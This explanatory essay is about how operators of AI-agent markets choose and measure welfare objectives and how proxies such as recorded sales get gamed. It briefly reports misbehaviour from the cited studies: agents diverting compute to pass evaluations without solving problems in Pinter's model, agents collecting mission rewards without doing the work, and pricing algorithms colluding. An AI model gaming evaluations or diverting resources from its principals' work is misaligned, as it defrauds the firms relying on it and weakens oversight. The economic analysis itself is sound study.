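# Choosing a welfare objective for a market of AI agents, and how its measures get gamed

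## What an agent market is and what a welfare objective does in it

An agent market is a market in which AI agents make offers, choose and transact on behalf of people or organisations, called their principals. The operator runs the market and sets its rules and fees. A welfare objective is a standard for judging how well the market as a whole serves the people it affects, such as the largest total gain or the best result for whoever ends up worst off. Most of the tools for choosing one come from two older branches of economics. Welfare economics provides ways to compare outcomes that are good for some people and bad for others, and mechanism design is the study of which rules lead self-interested participants to a given outcome.

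### One purchase, from instruction to payment

A woman wants a second-hand lamp to draw by. She tells her agent to spend no more than $30 and to get the lamp to her by Friday. The agent turns this into search terms and queries a marketplace, whose software returns lamps in some order. Her agent picks one near the top that looks bright enough. The lamp is listed at $28, and the seller has told their own agent how low to go. The two agents trade offers and settle at $25. The buyer's agent pays, and the marketplace operator keeps $2 and passes $23 to the seller. The buyer finds out whether she can draw by the lamp only after it arrives.

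Most of these steps already happen in ordinary shops. Forter, a company that screens online purchases for fraud, counted agents' orders in *Agentic BFCM* (2026) and described two ways that agents check out. Some, including ChatGPT, use a commerce protocol, a shared format through which the store hands its checkout to the software. Others, such as Meta's Muse, fill the cart and type in the address on the store's normal pages, as a shopper would. In November 2026, OpenAI unveiled a wallet that connects to the large card networks and lets an agent pay within limits its user sets (Wahba, 2026, *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*).

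Shopping by AI agents is still small in scale. Agents' orders on Forter's network in late November 2026 were 197 times the level of the previous year's peak season, but they grew from a base near zero. Wahba cites an analysis by the consultancy Bain that attributes less than 1% of retailers' web traffic to AI assistants. The agents also make many mistakes. Visa sent 22 of them on 15 shopping trips each, for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, and only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents never asked important questions, such as whether the television had to work with games.

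Retailers also differ in how much access they give agents, and Amazon blocks outside ones (PYMNTS, *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door*, 2026). Most of this activity involves agents on only one side of the market. Choudary (2026) points out in *Agents* that a buyer's agent by itself changes where a shopper enters a familiar market, while agents on both sides could change how the market coordinates. Markets with agents on both sides exist in places. Companies use agents to negotiate supplier contracts (PYMNTS, *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t*, 2026), and in Anthropic's Project Deal agents haggled over employees' belongings.

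### Who gets what from a trade

Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for someone. It has no natural unit, so economists often work in money instead. Suppose the buyer would pay at most $30 for the lamp, and the seller would accept no less than $18 before any fee. At a price of $25, the buyer gains $5. The seller receives $25, pays the $2 fee and gives up a lamp they value at $18, so they also gain $5. The operator gains $2 if handling the sale costs it nothing.

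Total surplus is the value buyers place on what they get minus sellers' costs, measured in money and summed over all trades. Here it is 30 − 18 = 12, which is also the sum of the buyer's gain of 5, the seller's gain of 5 and the fee of 2. Neither the price nor the fee appears in that subtraction. A price of 21 would give the buyer 9 and the seller 1, and the total would still be 12. The fee changes the total only if it exceeds 12, because then no price leaves both sides better off and the trade doesn't happen.

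Principals' welfare is how well off the people behind the agents are, by their own considered judgement or another stated standard. It can differ from the figures above because those are based on what the buyer's agent said the lamp was worth to her. Suppose the agent misunderstood what she wanted, and she would really have paid only 20 for the lamp because it is too dim to draw by.

| | Lamp worth 30 to the buyer | Lamp worth only 20 |
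|---|---|---|
| Buyer | 5 | −5 |
| Seller | 5 | 5 |
| Operator | 2 | 2 |
| Total surplus | 12 | 2 |
| Sales the operator records | 25 | 25 |

The operator's books show its fee and the bottom row, and both are the same in the two columns. Recorded sales are a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for welfare, which nobody can measure directly.

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once people use it as a target. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." He meant the regularities that central bankers had relied on to steer the money supply. An operator that pays a bonus per sale has the same problem, because sellers' agents can produce sales more cheaply than they can produce good lamps.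 The law has several forms, and the one that matters most in markets involves participants with goals of their own.

An equilibrium is a state in which no participant gains by changing only its own strategy. A rule can look excellent at first and poor once every agent has adjusted to it, so it is usually better to judge the rule by the equilibrium it leads to.

### Where an objective enters

Few operators explicitly adopt a formula for welfare. Instead, they set the objective through ordinary engineering decisions. The most obvious of these is the ranking formula, because an agent that stops reading after twenty results will never deal with the twenty-first seller. The choice of agent matters too. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents that users bring to the platform from "bowling-shoe" agents, which the platform lends them for use there. Bowling-shoe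 agents have better access to the platform's data and tools, but they may also steer users towards whatever suits the platform.

Fees can also influence how agents behave. A flat charge per sale discourages small trades, and a charge per query discourages idle searching. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for websites, already lets site owners bill software for crawling their pages. Shahidi and colleagues see this as a way of making participants pay for the costs they impose on others.

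The choice of welfare objective is harder to see in a matching algorithm. One example is deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962 for markets such as college admissions. One side makes proposals, and each member of the other side holds on to the best one so far and rejects the rest. Those it rejects try their next choice, until nobody has a proposal left to make. The result is stable, meaning that no two participants would both rather leave their partners for each other. But there may be several stable results, and the algorithm always produces the one that is best for the proposing side and worst for the receiving side. Having employers' agents propose to workers' agents, rather than the reverse, looks like a configuration setting, but it favors employers over workers.

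Rewards, such as credits for new sellers or rebates for frequent traders, increase whatever they pay for. Dashboards also shape the market, but more slowly. If the staff look at completed orders every Monday, they will tend to keep the rule changes that raised completed orders and drop the others. After a year, completed orders will have become the market's objective, even though no one proposed it.

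### Accidental and intentional markets

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, argues at length for designing agent economies deliberately. It classifies these economies by two properties. The first is origin, which is whether people build the economy deliberately or it grows as they adopt agents. The second is permeability, the extent to which events inside it affect the ordinary economy and the reverse. Tomašev and colleagues expect the present course to lead to a vast economy that is both accidental and highly permeable. They doubt that any single actor could change this, because permeability results from everyone's combined choices.

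Forter's figures fit the prediction so far. In early September 2026, 15% of agents' orders on its network went through stores' own pages. By the last week of November, after Muse arrived, the share was 80%. Stores built those pages for human shoppers, so most of these purchases took place in markets that nobody had designed for agents.

Tomašev and colleagues worry that fast software can destabilize a market without the right barriers, as in the flash crash of 2010, when automated trading made share prices suddenly collapse. They also worry about inequality. In experiments, more capable agents already negotiate better deals for their users, and agents may bargain so much more often than people do that small advantages add up.

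Their proposals include auctions with equal budgets. In one example, two agents want the same holiday accommodation on the same date. One gives way in return for payment from the other in a special currency, which it spends on something its user cares about more. If every user starts with the same amount of this currency, an idea taken from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, a rich user cannot simply outbid a poor one. The result counts as fair if nobody would swap their own purchases and leftover currency for anyone else's. They also discuss "mission" economies, which reward agents for progress on a collective goal such as slowing climate change. They report critics' objections that missions reduce complicated problems to simple formulas, pick winners in advance, and can damage one goal in pursuit of another. Agents may also learn to collect the reward without doing the work.

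None of this is backed by a trial of such a market. Even with equal budgets, a better agent still bids better, as Tomašev and colleagues concede, and people without an agent get nothing from the auction. The argument is more convincing about the weakness of unplanned markets than about how to fix it. There is no particular reason to expect good results from an arrangement that nobody chose for its results, but it does not follow that an operator would choose a better one.

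### Why agents could help, and why they could hurt

The title of *The Coasean Singularity?* refers to Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that transaction costs explain much of how people organise firms and markets. These are the costs of learning prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that the other side keeps to them. Agents can do most of this work very cheaply. Shahidi and colleagues expect several gains. An agent that compares everything on offer makes it harder for a firm to profit from confusion, as phone companies do when customers misjudge how much they will call. Sellers get a clearer picture of what people want. An agent can keep many negotiations open for months because it doesn't give up free time to do so. Algorithms such as deferred acceptance, which require each participant to rank a large number of options, become practical once an agent can draft the ranking from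 a paragraph about its principal's tastes.

The losses come from the same savings in effort. If a tailored job application takes no effort, applicants send far more of them, and employers have a harder time finding the right candidate. The market gets worse but stays in this equilibrium because no applicant gains by stopping alone. Prices may also become harder to read. Price differences between sellers largely survived the internet, though many economists had expected it to eliminate them, and firms facing constant comparison by software have a strong incentive to make comparison harder still. Even where agents make a market more efficient, sellers who learn more about each buyer may keep most of the gain. Shahidi and colleagues leave the net effect on welfare as an empirical question, which seems right.

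*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) uses the theory of competitive markets. One of that theory's central theorems holds that, under ideal conditions, a competitive equilibrium is efficient, meaning that no one can gain without someone else losing. Agents bring real markets closer to those conditions by making it easier to shop around. But agents also misread their principals, and prices can then fail to reflect what people want. This problem disappears if each buyer is small relative to the market and the errors are independent and average out to zero. Independence looks doubtful, because in the week to 29 November three agents, Muse, Grok and ChatGPT, placed 90% of the agent orders that Forter counted, and a quirk in one of them would be repeated across a great many buyers.

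### Does a market need an objective at all?

A serious case that it does not goes back to Friedrich Hayek. He argued in 1945 that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people, much of it never written down, and that prices put it to use without anyone having to collect it. In the second volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1976), he argued that a market has no purpose of its own and serves the separate, often conflicting purposes of the people who trade in it. As in a game, one can ask whether the participants kept to the rules, but it makes little sense to call the outcome unjust when nobody arranged it. An operator who followed Hayek would publish its rules, enforce contracts, punish fraud, treat all comers alike and leave the results alone. To do more, it would need to know the 30 and the 18 behind every trade, and it would be imposing its own ends on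 principals who never agreed to them.

Somebody still has to write the ranking rule, and rules that are all general, public and the same for everyone can send the money to different people. Suppose a second seller offers an equally good lamp that costs only 10 to supply, but charges 26 because its agent bargains harder. Sorting by price puts the first lamp on top, and if it sells, the buyer gains 5 and the total surplus is 12. Sorting by total surplus, if the operator could do it, would put the second lamp on top, with a gain of 4 for the buyer and a total surplus of 20. Sorting by date favours whoever listed first, and a random order favours a seller who lists the same lamp twenty times.

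Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, observes that even when principals authorise each of their agents' bargains, nobody authorises the going prices and standard terms that thousands of bargains produce. He cites simulations in which pricing algorithms learned, without communicating, to charge more than competition would allow. Every sale in such a market could satisfy a rule against fraud.

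Hayek himself accepted that rules can be judged. In the same volume he suggested that a good society is one that makes the chances of anyone picked at random as great as possible. That is a welfare objective, which he applied to rules but refused to apply to particular results.

Much of his position survives the reply. The operator sees the 25 but never the 30 or the 18, so it has reason to use its objective to choose among general rules and let the bids settle individual trades. Its principals disagree about ends, so it owes them a public statement of the objective and the option of leaving for a rival market, though that option is worth less where a dominant retailer keeps outside agents out. Publishing a numerical target is risky because every seller's agent then knows exactly what to imitate, whereas a ban on fraud gives them much less to exploit.

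## Deciding whose welfare counts, inside and outside the market

The narrowest measure of welfare counts only buyers. For the lamp that sold for $25, that is the buyer's gain of $5. Adding the seller's gain brings the figure to $10, and adding the operator's fee brings it to $12, the total surplus. All three figures leave out people who are affected by the sale but take no part in it, such as a neighbour kept awake by noise from the seller's workshop. They also leave out people who wanted the lamp but had no agent to find it. The widest measure might include the AI agents themselves.

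### Buyers' gains or everyone's gains

Economists have argued for decades about whether to count sellers' gains, mostly in competition law, where an authority may have to rule on a merger that cuts costs but raises prices. Under a total-surplus standard, the authority adds buyers' and sellers' gains, so the price rise in itself only transfers money from buyers to sellers. Under a consumer-surplus standard, it counts only buyers' gains, so a merger that raises prices fails however much it saves.

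The difference can be very large when AI agents set the prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), language models set prices for competing sellers of an identical product, and all the customers bought from the cheapest. In one setup, each agent read the full price history, including its rival's prices, before setting a new price every period. Buyers got 15% of the surplus. In another, the agents saw only a summary of their own past results and revised their pricing every 25 or 50 periods, and buyers got 95%. When an agent of this second type faced a conventional pricing algorithm, buyers got 72–84%. Total surplus was the same in every case because customers bought the same amount. An operator who tracked only total surplus would have had no reason to prefer any of these markets.

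Bichler and colleagues also simulated a market in which the products differed and high prices drove some customers away. In that market, the first setup destroyed 12.9% of the welfare available at competitive prices, and a version of the second destroyed 0.8%. A total-surplus standard includes this loss, but the loss is small compared with the amounts transferred. The exact percentages deserve little weight because each setup was run only five or ten times.

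The best argument for total surplus is that the money buyers lose goes to sellers, who are principals too. In a second-hand market, the same person may sell in March and buy in April. Taken literally, a consumer standard would also set the price of the lamp at 20, leaving the seller with 18 after the fee and no gain. Sellers with any cost the operator had overlooked would then leave, and buyers would lose their gains too. Buyers are also not always the weaker side, since in a job market they are the employers.

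Total surplus makes overcharging look harmless as long as nobody stops buying. Defenders of total surplus usually reply that taxes and benefits can correct the distribution afterwards, but an operator can't count on a government to do that for its particular buyers.

A designer can also give sellers' gains a weight between 0 and 1 and add them to buyers' gains, as David Baron and Roger Myerson did in a 1982 paper on regulating monopolies. With any weight below 1, the market where buyers keep 95% ranks above the one where they keep 15%, so the designer can choose between those two without settling on a number. The number matters when a rule raises the total but hurts buyers. If a change lifts total surplus from 100 to 110 while buyers' gains fall from 60 to 55, sellers' gains rise from 40 to 55, and the change is an improvement only if their weight is above one third. If the operator has to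 publish the weight, it is easier to argue with than a preference for "efficiency".

The operator's gains also belong in the total, though an operator that decides how much its fees count has a conflict of interest. All these sums are measured in money, which gives wealthier principals more influence.

### When somebody else bears the cost

Suppose two agents arrange an overnight job at the workshop, and each principal gains 10. The neighbour loses sleep they would have paid 25 to keep. The measured surplus is +20, but the true change in welfare is −5. The neighbour's loss is an externality, a cost or benefit of a trade that falls on someone outside it.

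Now the operator adds a charge of 25 to every such job. The two principals have only 20 to share, so no price leaves both better off, and the job doesn't happen. Welfare is 0 instead of −5. A pair who would gain 40 between them still go ahead and keep 15 after the charge, which is also what society gains after subtracting the neighbour's loss. Economists call this a Pigovian tax, after Arthur Pigou. It doesn't matter which side pays it, because the price adjusts.

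To set the charge, the operator has to know the harm but not the gains. This is an advantage, because the agents already have a rough estimate of what the job is worth to their principals and can compare it with 25. But an average figure for the harm may not be good enough. Suppose half the jobs are quiet and do 5 of harm, while the other half are loud and do 45, so the average is still 25. A pair who would gain 20 from a quiet job give it up, though it would have produced a net gain of 15. A pair who would gain 30 from a loud job go ahead, producing a net loss of 15. The operator therefore needs some observable sign of which jobs are loud. It also needs to know whether jobs will move to a rival market that doesn't charge, because that would leave the neighbour no better off.

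The charge doesn't compensate the neighbour either. If the pair who gain 40 go ahead, the neighbour still loses 25 unless the operator hands over the money, and promising to do so gives every neighbour a reason to exaggerate their losses. Ronald Coase pointed out in 1960 that the parties could bargain instead. The neighbour would pay up to 25 for quiet and the pair would accept anything over 20, so a deal is possible, and an agent acting for the neighbour could negotiate it with little effort. But then the neighbour pays for sleep they used to get for free, and people learn to threaten noise in order to be paid. Bargaining also breaks down when the same harm is spread over 2,500 people who lose a cent each, because none of them has much reason to contribute.

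Losses caused by competition don't call for an externality charge. When a seller whose lamp costs 10 to supply wins a sale from one whose lamp costs 18, the second seller loses the 5 it would have gained. Charging for that loss would protect high-cost sellers from low-cost ones. The buyer and the new seller together gain at least as much as the second seller loses, whereas the neighbour's lost sleep is not a gain to anyone else. A designer who cares about distribution may still want to help the losing seller, but an externality charge is the wrong tool.

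### Joining because everyone else has

Sometimes a market harms its own customers, even though they keep using it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) studied this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, with more than 1,000 American college students and two platforms, TikTok and Instagram. They first asked each user for the smallest payment they would accept to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else stayed on the platform. A computer drew a random offer, and a student the researchers selected would receive it if it was above their minimum. Overstating their minimum could only lose the student a deal they would have liked.

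The second question was the same, except that the researchers would also have asked the other participating students at the university to deactivate. For the third, each student decided for all the participants, including themselves, and stated how much they would pay, or need to be paid, to have everyone deactivate.

| Average answer, four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment required to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
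| Payment required to quit when the others are also asked to | $39 | $37 |
| Payment offered to have everyone quit | $24 | $6 |
| Users who would pay for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |

The sign changes because the first and third questions compare using TikTok with different alternatives. Let u(1, X) be a person's utility from using a free product when a share X of other people use it, and u(0, X) their utility from staying out. Ordinary consumer surplus is u(1, X) − u(0, X). Most studies set the second term to zero, assuming that a product has no effect on people who don't use it. If missing out hurts, the term is negative, and subtracting it makes the surplus bigger. To find out whether the product's existence makes people better off, the right comparison is with a world where nobody uses it, which leaves only u(1, X). The TikTok averages are 55 on the first measure and −24 on the second,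 so the implied u(0, X) is −79, which means users valued TikTok mostly because it protected them from being the only one without it.

Ordinary consumer surplus also leaves out people who never joined, counting them as zero. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average payment offered to switch TikTok off across a campus rises from $24 to $43 when non-users are included.

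The evidence that the trap exists is stronger than the estimates of the averages. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused probably like the platforms more. Still, 39% of the refusers said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who were willing. Students put the chance that the mass Instagram switch-off would happen at about 45%, so they had some reason to take the question seriously. To test whether students simply enjoy voting against technology companies, Bursztyn and colleagues ran the same experiment on map apps and found that the average user wanted the product to exist.

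The flood of effortless job applications could have the same structure. A subscription to the software that writes them may be worth $50 a month to each applicant, even though all of them wish that nobody had it. An operator that treated subscription revenue as evidence of welfare would then mistake a loss for a gain. It could also increase that revenue by making life harder for people without the product. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of the green bubbles in which iPhones display messages from Android phones. A marketplace where sellers answered agents in seconds and left human enquiries until the next day would have a similar effect.

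People who have already joined a platform can also be trapped. In the model of *Strategic Expression, Popularity Traps, and Welfare in Social Media* (2026), users who post a popular opinion instead of their own can all end up worse off than if they had posted honestly, because the views they hold in common disappear from the platform.

### People who have no agent

Suppose a restaurant releases ten tables for Saturday night at a fixed price. The tables used to go to whoever got through by phone, but now agents take all ten in the first second. If the agents' principals enjoy the meal about as much as the callers would have, total surplus is about the same, but people without an agent have lost their chance of a table. The booking data don't show this loss because they don't record people who call and find the restaurant full.

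The special currency that Tomašev and colleagues propose for agents could also keep a crash among agents from immediately reaching everyone else, if its exchange into ordinary money were supervised. It would not help the person who can't get a table, who is already outside the agent market. Reserving three of the ten tables for people who ring would help that person more directly, as would a free basic agent if it were quick enough to get a table. In either case, the operator should count failed booking attempts and compare what people pay with and without an agent.

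### Charging advertisers for the harm their ads do

Online advertising has a well-developed method for including people who don't bid. Advertisers bid for space on a web page, but the readers, who have to put up with the winning ad, have no say in the auction. Abrams and Schwarz (2007), in *Ad auction design and user experience*, proposed charging each advertiser for the effect of its ad on them. Stourm and Bax (2014), in *Incorporating Hidden Costs of Annoying Ads in Display Auctions*, explain the procedure for a single ad slot. The platform estimates the hidden cost of each ad and subtracts it from the bid. The highest adjusted bid wins, and the winner pays the runner-up's adjusted bid plus the hidden cost of its own ad. Three advertisers from their example are enough to show the effect:

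| Advertiser | Bid | Hidden cost | Adjusted bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.04 | 2.20 | 3.84 |
| B | 5.57 | 2.67 | 2.90 |
| C | 4.50 | −0.09 | 4.59 |

In an ordinary second-price auction, A wins and pays B's bid of 5.57. A's ad then drives away enough readers to cost the platform 2.20 in later revenue, leaving it with 3.37. With the charge, C wins. C's hidden cost is negative because readers like its ad, so it pays 3.84 − 0.09 = 3.75, and the platform gets the 0.09 back later from extra visits, for a total of 3.84. The winning advertiser's profit is also higher, at 0.75 instead of 0.47. Since the price doesn't depend on the winner's own bid, each advertiser does best by bidding what the slot is worth to it.

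The numbers are invented, and if annoying ads also sell more, the charge can raise the platform's revenue at the advertisers' expense unless enough advertisers compete for the slot. Stourm and Bax still prefer it to the usual practice of banning the worst ads. Under a ban, advertisers whose annoying ads work well have an incentive to make them as annoying as the limit allows, whereas a charge rewards them each time they make an ad less annoying.

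*Collecting Charges for Ad Impact on User Experience for Different Price Types* (Bax, 2019) covers advertisers who pay only for clicks, although every view does harm. Suppose an advertiser bids $2 per click, one view in twenty leads to a click, and each view does 4 cents of harm. The bid is worth 10 cents per view, so it enters the auction at 6 cents. If the ad wins, the advertiser pays an extra 4 cents divided by 1/20, or 80 cents, per click to cover the harm from twenty views. If the expected harm exceeds the value of the bid, the ad stays out of the auction. An agent marketplace could use the same arithmetic for sellers who pay a commission per sale but message hundreds of agents to make each sale.

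Stourm and Bax define hidden cost as the future revenue that the platform loses. This definition is weak because it reflects the harm to readers only to the extent that annoyed readers leave. A student who stays on a platform because all their friends are there can be very annoyed without reducing the platform's revenue. An operator that wants to protect such people has to estimate the harm directly, for instance by asking how much they would need to be paid to put up with the ad.

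### What two theorems prove about AI delegates

The charges so far assume that the agents want what their principals want. Two theory papers from 2026 examine what happens when they don't. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) starts from the theorem that an ideal competitive market is efficient and restates it for an economy where AI systems choose on people's behalf. Equilibrium is then efficient for everyone on a list of those whose welfare counts, provided that somebody fixes the list before trading starts and several other conditions hold. No participant can be big enough to move prices, and everyone on the list must always want a little more of something. Every exchange must come with reliable information about quality and liability. The rights that people care about must have a price, an owner or legal protection. Anyone who reshapes another person's beliefs or desires must either pay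 for it or face rules that govern it. Finally, each delegate must either share its principal's objective or face a cost that leads it to choose as the principal would have.

The proof is the classical one. Suppose some other feasible outcome would make one person better off and nobody worse off. The goods that person would receive must cost more than they can spend, or they would have bought them already. Everyone else's goods must cost at least as much as what they have now. The alternative would therefore be worth more in total, at current prices, than anything the economy can produce, so it cannot be feasible.

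Most of the difficulty is in the condition on delegates, and Perrier also derives a limit on the principal's loss when that condition fails. Let D be the delegate's score for an option minus the option's true value to the principal. The delegate picks the option with the highest score, so the principal loses at most D for the chosen option minus D for the best one. Suppose the dim lamp is again worth 20 to the buyer, but her agent scores it 30. A bright lamp at the same price is worth 27 to her, but the agent scores it 24. The agent buys the dim lamp and she loses 7, within the limit of 10 − (−3) = 13. The formula requires the score and the true value to be on the same scale, and an operator will rarely know a principal's true valuation.

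If a condition fails, the market may still be efficient, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The list of people whose welfare counts matters just as much. Perrier includes all humans by default, but an operator could apply the same reasoning to its own principals alone and satisfy every condition while a neighbour who isn't on the list can't sleep.

AI systems' welfare counts only if someone decides to include it. Perrier excludes tools and delegates but includes systems that run their own economic affairs or can suffer, and takes no position on whether any current system qualifies. One view is that an agent bargaining over a lamp has nothing at stake, and that its apparent preferences are its principal's instructions. The opposing view is that if some systems do have experiences, leaving them out repeats an old mistake about whose suffering matters. On either view, skill at bargaining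 is not evidence of welfare. There is also a practical reason to keep agents out of a market's objective for now, which is that one principal can run a thousand copies, so counting agents would give the most weight to whoever ran the most software. An operator that takes the possibility of AI welfare seriously can address it in rules on how people treat the systems.

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter 2026, Bank for International Settlements) assumes that agents are misaligned. Each firm hands its computing capacity to an agent, which divides it between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing an evaluation without solving the problem. The agent values both the firm's profit and its own score on the unauthorised task. The owner knows this but can't enforce how the agent uses the capacity. As agents divert more capacity in total, an accident that destroys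 part of every firm's output becomes more likely.

Price changes limit diversion to some extent. When agents divert more, firms have less useful AI for their staff to use and want fewer workers. Wages fall, the remaining useful work becomes more profitable, and agents return to it. The risk of an accident encourages diversion, because an accident would cut profits but not the score. If that effect is strong enough, the same economy can have several equilibria. In one of Pinter's examples, agents divert about 3%, 35% or 87% of capacity, depending on what they expect the others to do.

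The welfare result is that a single-sector economy installs too much AI if agents divert some capacity and the feedback from risk is not too strong. A small coordinated cut would then leave people better off. This is partly because more AI raises wages, which moves money from owners to workers. That transfer alone would be no more an externality than the lamp seller's lost sale. But higher wages also make useful work less profitable, so misaligned agents divert more capacity, which does real harm.

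With two sectors the answer can reverse. If the economy makes software and devices that people use together, more AI in the device sector makes software relatively scarce and expensive, which draws the software agents back to useful work. In Pinter's numerical example, a small charge on AI capacity in one sector raises welfare, while the same kind of charge in the other lowers it. The reversal disappears if the two goods are close enough substitutes, and the feedback from risk disappears if an accident lowers the agent's score as much as it lowers profits. To get realistic magnitudes, Pinter asked language models for plausible parameters. Their central answers implied little diversion, but they are very thin evidence about the size of the problem.

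The model shows that a charge set correctly for the direct harm can still backfire through its effect on other agents. An operator should try such a charge in part of the market first and watch what happens in the rest.

### From a list of outsiders to a rule

Suppose agents book short stays in city flats, and the operator wants to know whom it has left out. It can start by tracing one booking from the first query to the guest's departure and listing everyone it affects, such as the neighbours and whoever collects the rubbish. It should then do the same for ten thousand bookings in the same district, because some effects only appear at that scale, such as higher rents for local tenants, or agents crowding one another out of the booking system. It should also add people who tried to book and failed, including those without an agent. Finally, it needs to find people who take part but wish nobody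 did. Their bookings look like everyone else's, so it has to ask participants something like the third question in the social media experiment.

For each entry, the operator then asks whether someone else gains what was lost. The tenants' higher rent goes to landlords, so it is mostly a transfer. It still matters, but as a question of distribution, to be settled along with the weight on sellers' gains. The neighbours' lost sleep and the extra rubbish are losses with no matching gain.

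A price suits rubbish because the operator can measure the cost of collection, that cost is much the same for every stay, and an error of a dollar does little damage. But neighbours may tolerate thirty nights of noise a year and find two hundred unbearable, and a charge that is slightly too low could lead to two hundred. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) shows that when the regulator is uncertain about costs, a limit does better than a price if the harm from one more unit rises steeply compared with the cost of cutting back. A limit is also better when the harm can't be undone. A cap on nights per building therefore suits noise better than a charge. The operator has to count nights by address rather than by account, or a landlord with five accounts gets five allowances.

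The tenants need a representative because they know more than the operator about how the bookings affect the district, and because part of the dispute is whether their loss should count at all, which measurement can't settle. A tenants' association could have access to the booking data and the right to object to rule changes before they take effect. Its funding shouldn't depend on the operator's goodwill, and the tenants should be able to replace it.

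Where decisions come too fast for meetings, the representative could be an agent that spends a fixed yearly budget to block particular bookings. If it exaggerated the harm of one booking, it would have less to spend on the next. The association could also set the charge for a noisy stay, a figure the operator lacks. Somebody other than the association should then keep the money, because otherwise the association would make the most by setting a charge that lets the noise continue.

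## Inferring people's welfare from what their agents bid and choose

The operator of an agent market can't observe people's welfare, but it can see their agents' offers, purchases and refusals. Economists have long used this kind of data to work out what people want through revealed preference, the inference that someone who chose A when B was available prefers A to B. In an agent market, the operator has to infer the principal's preference from the agent's choice, and then the principal's welfare from that preference. The first inference can fail because the agent misread its principal, and the second because the principal regrets getting exactly what they asked for.

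### What a consistency test can prove

Paul Samuelson proposed the method in 1938 because he wanted a theory of demand that didn't depend on utility, which nobody could observe. His main condition was that a shopper who buys A when they could have afforded B never buys B when they could afford A.

Suppose an agent buys stationery for an office. In March, pens cost $1 and notebooks $2, and the agent buys one pen and two notebooks for $5. Two pens and one notebook would have cost $4. In April the prices swap, and the agent buys two pens and one notebook for $5, though the March basket would now have cost $4. If more stationery is better than less, no fixed preference can explain both purchases.

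Inconsistency can also hide in longer loops, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that loops are the only thing to check for. If a finite list of prices and purchases contains none, some utility function explains every purchase on it. To find one, the analyst looks for a utility U and a positive number λ for each purchase, so that for every pair of purchases i and j:

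U_j ≤ U_i + λ_i × (cost of basket j at prices i − cost of basket i at prices i)

Here λ_i is the utility of an extra dollar at the time of purchase i. For the stationery, the March prices require U_April ≤ U_March − λ_March, and the April prices require U_March ≤ U_April − λ_April. Adding these inequalities gives 0 ≤ −λ_March − λ_April, which is impossible when λ_March and λ_April are both positive.

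Passing the test proves that the purchases fit some utility function, but not whose it is. Suppose the model behind the lamp buyer's agent favors products with many reviews. If the agent always buys the most-reviewed lamp it can afford, it can pass perfectly, and the utility function the analyst recovers will describe the model's preference for reviews.

Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which language models behaved much like textbook utility maximisers, along with other work that disputes whether the models' preferences are stable. They add that developers train models to optimise without being sure what the models end up optimising. For an operator, an agent whose preferences are consistent but wrong can be worse than an erratic one, because its errors don't average out.

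### What agents know about their principals

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured how much an agent can learn from a short conversation. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude for five minutes about what they like to read, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. They also ranked ten books, and their agents' rankings agreed with theirs on 61% of the 45 pairs, compared with the 50% expected from a random ranking.

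This measure counts every mistake equally. Swapping someone's fourth and fifth choices harms them very little, while giving them their tenth choice instead of their first could waste a week of reading, so a score of 61% could reflect a small loss of welfare or a large one. Anthropic found that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mainly because the agents didn't know enough about their principals.

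Such errors can outweigh the benefit of a wider search. Hadfield and Koh describe a 2025 model by Annie Liang in which people look for partners through "AI clones", imperfect copies of themselves that can search an unlimited population. If a good match depends on enough characteristics, even small errors in the copies leave people worse off than if they had met two candidates in person.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents bargained over money on behalf of 69 employees. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each agent then had $100 to spend and couldn't ask its principal more questions. In the real market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic ran three more markets in parallel for comparison. In two of the four markets, each participant had an even chance of being represented by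 Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest.

For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. The median price was $12. A broken folding bike went from the same seller to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Neither person's valuation of the bike had changed, so the $27 gap reflects the agents' bargaining. At best, we can infer from a price that the buyer values the item at that much or more, and the seller at that much or less.

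Even those limits can be wrong. One man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The agent had judged his taste well, but a second snowboard was worth much less to him than the first. Another participant told her agent to buy itself a present for under $5, and it chose 19 ping-pong balls, for which it had offered $3. Applying revealed preference to her account would suggest that she wanted the balls, even though the agent bought them for itself.

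Agents may also make concessions for one another's sake. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, found that five models often acted as if they cared about other models' welfare, though the behaviour could have other causes. If a buyer's agent accepted a higher price because a seller's agent seemed distressed, the operator could wrongly infer that the buyer valued the item more.

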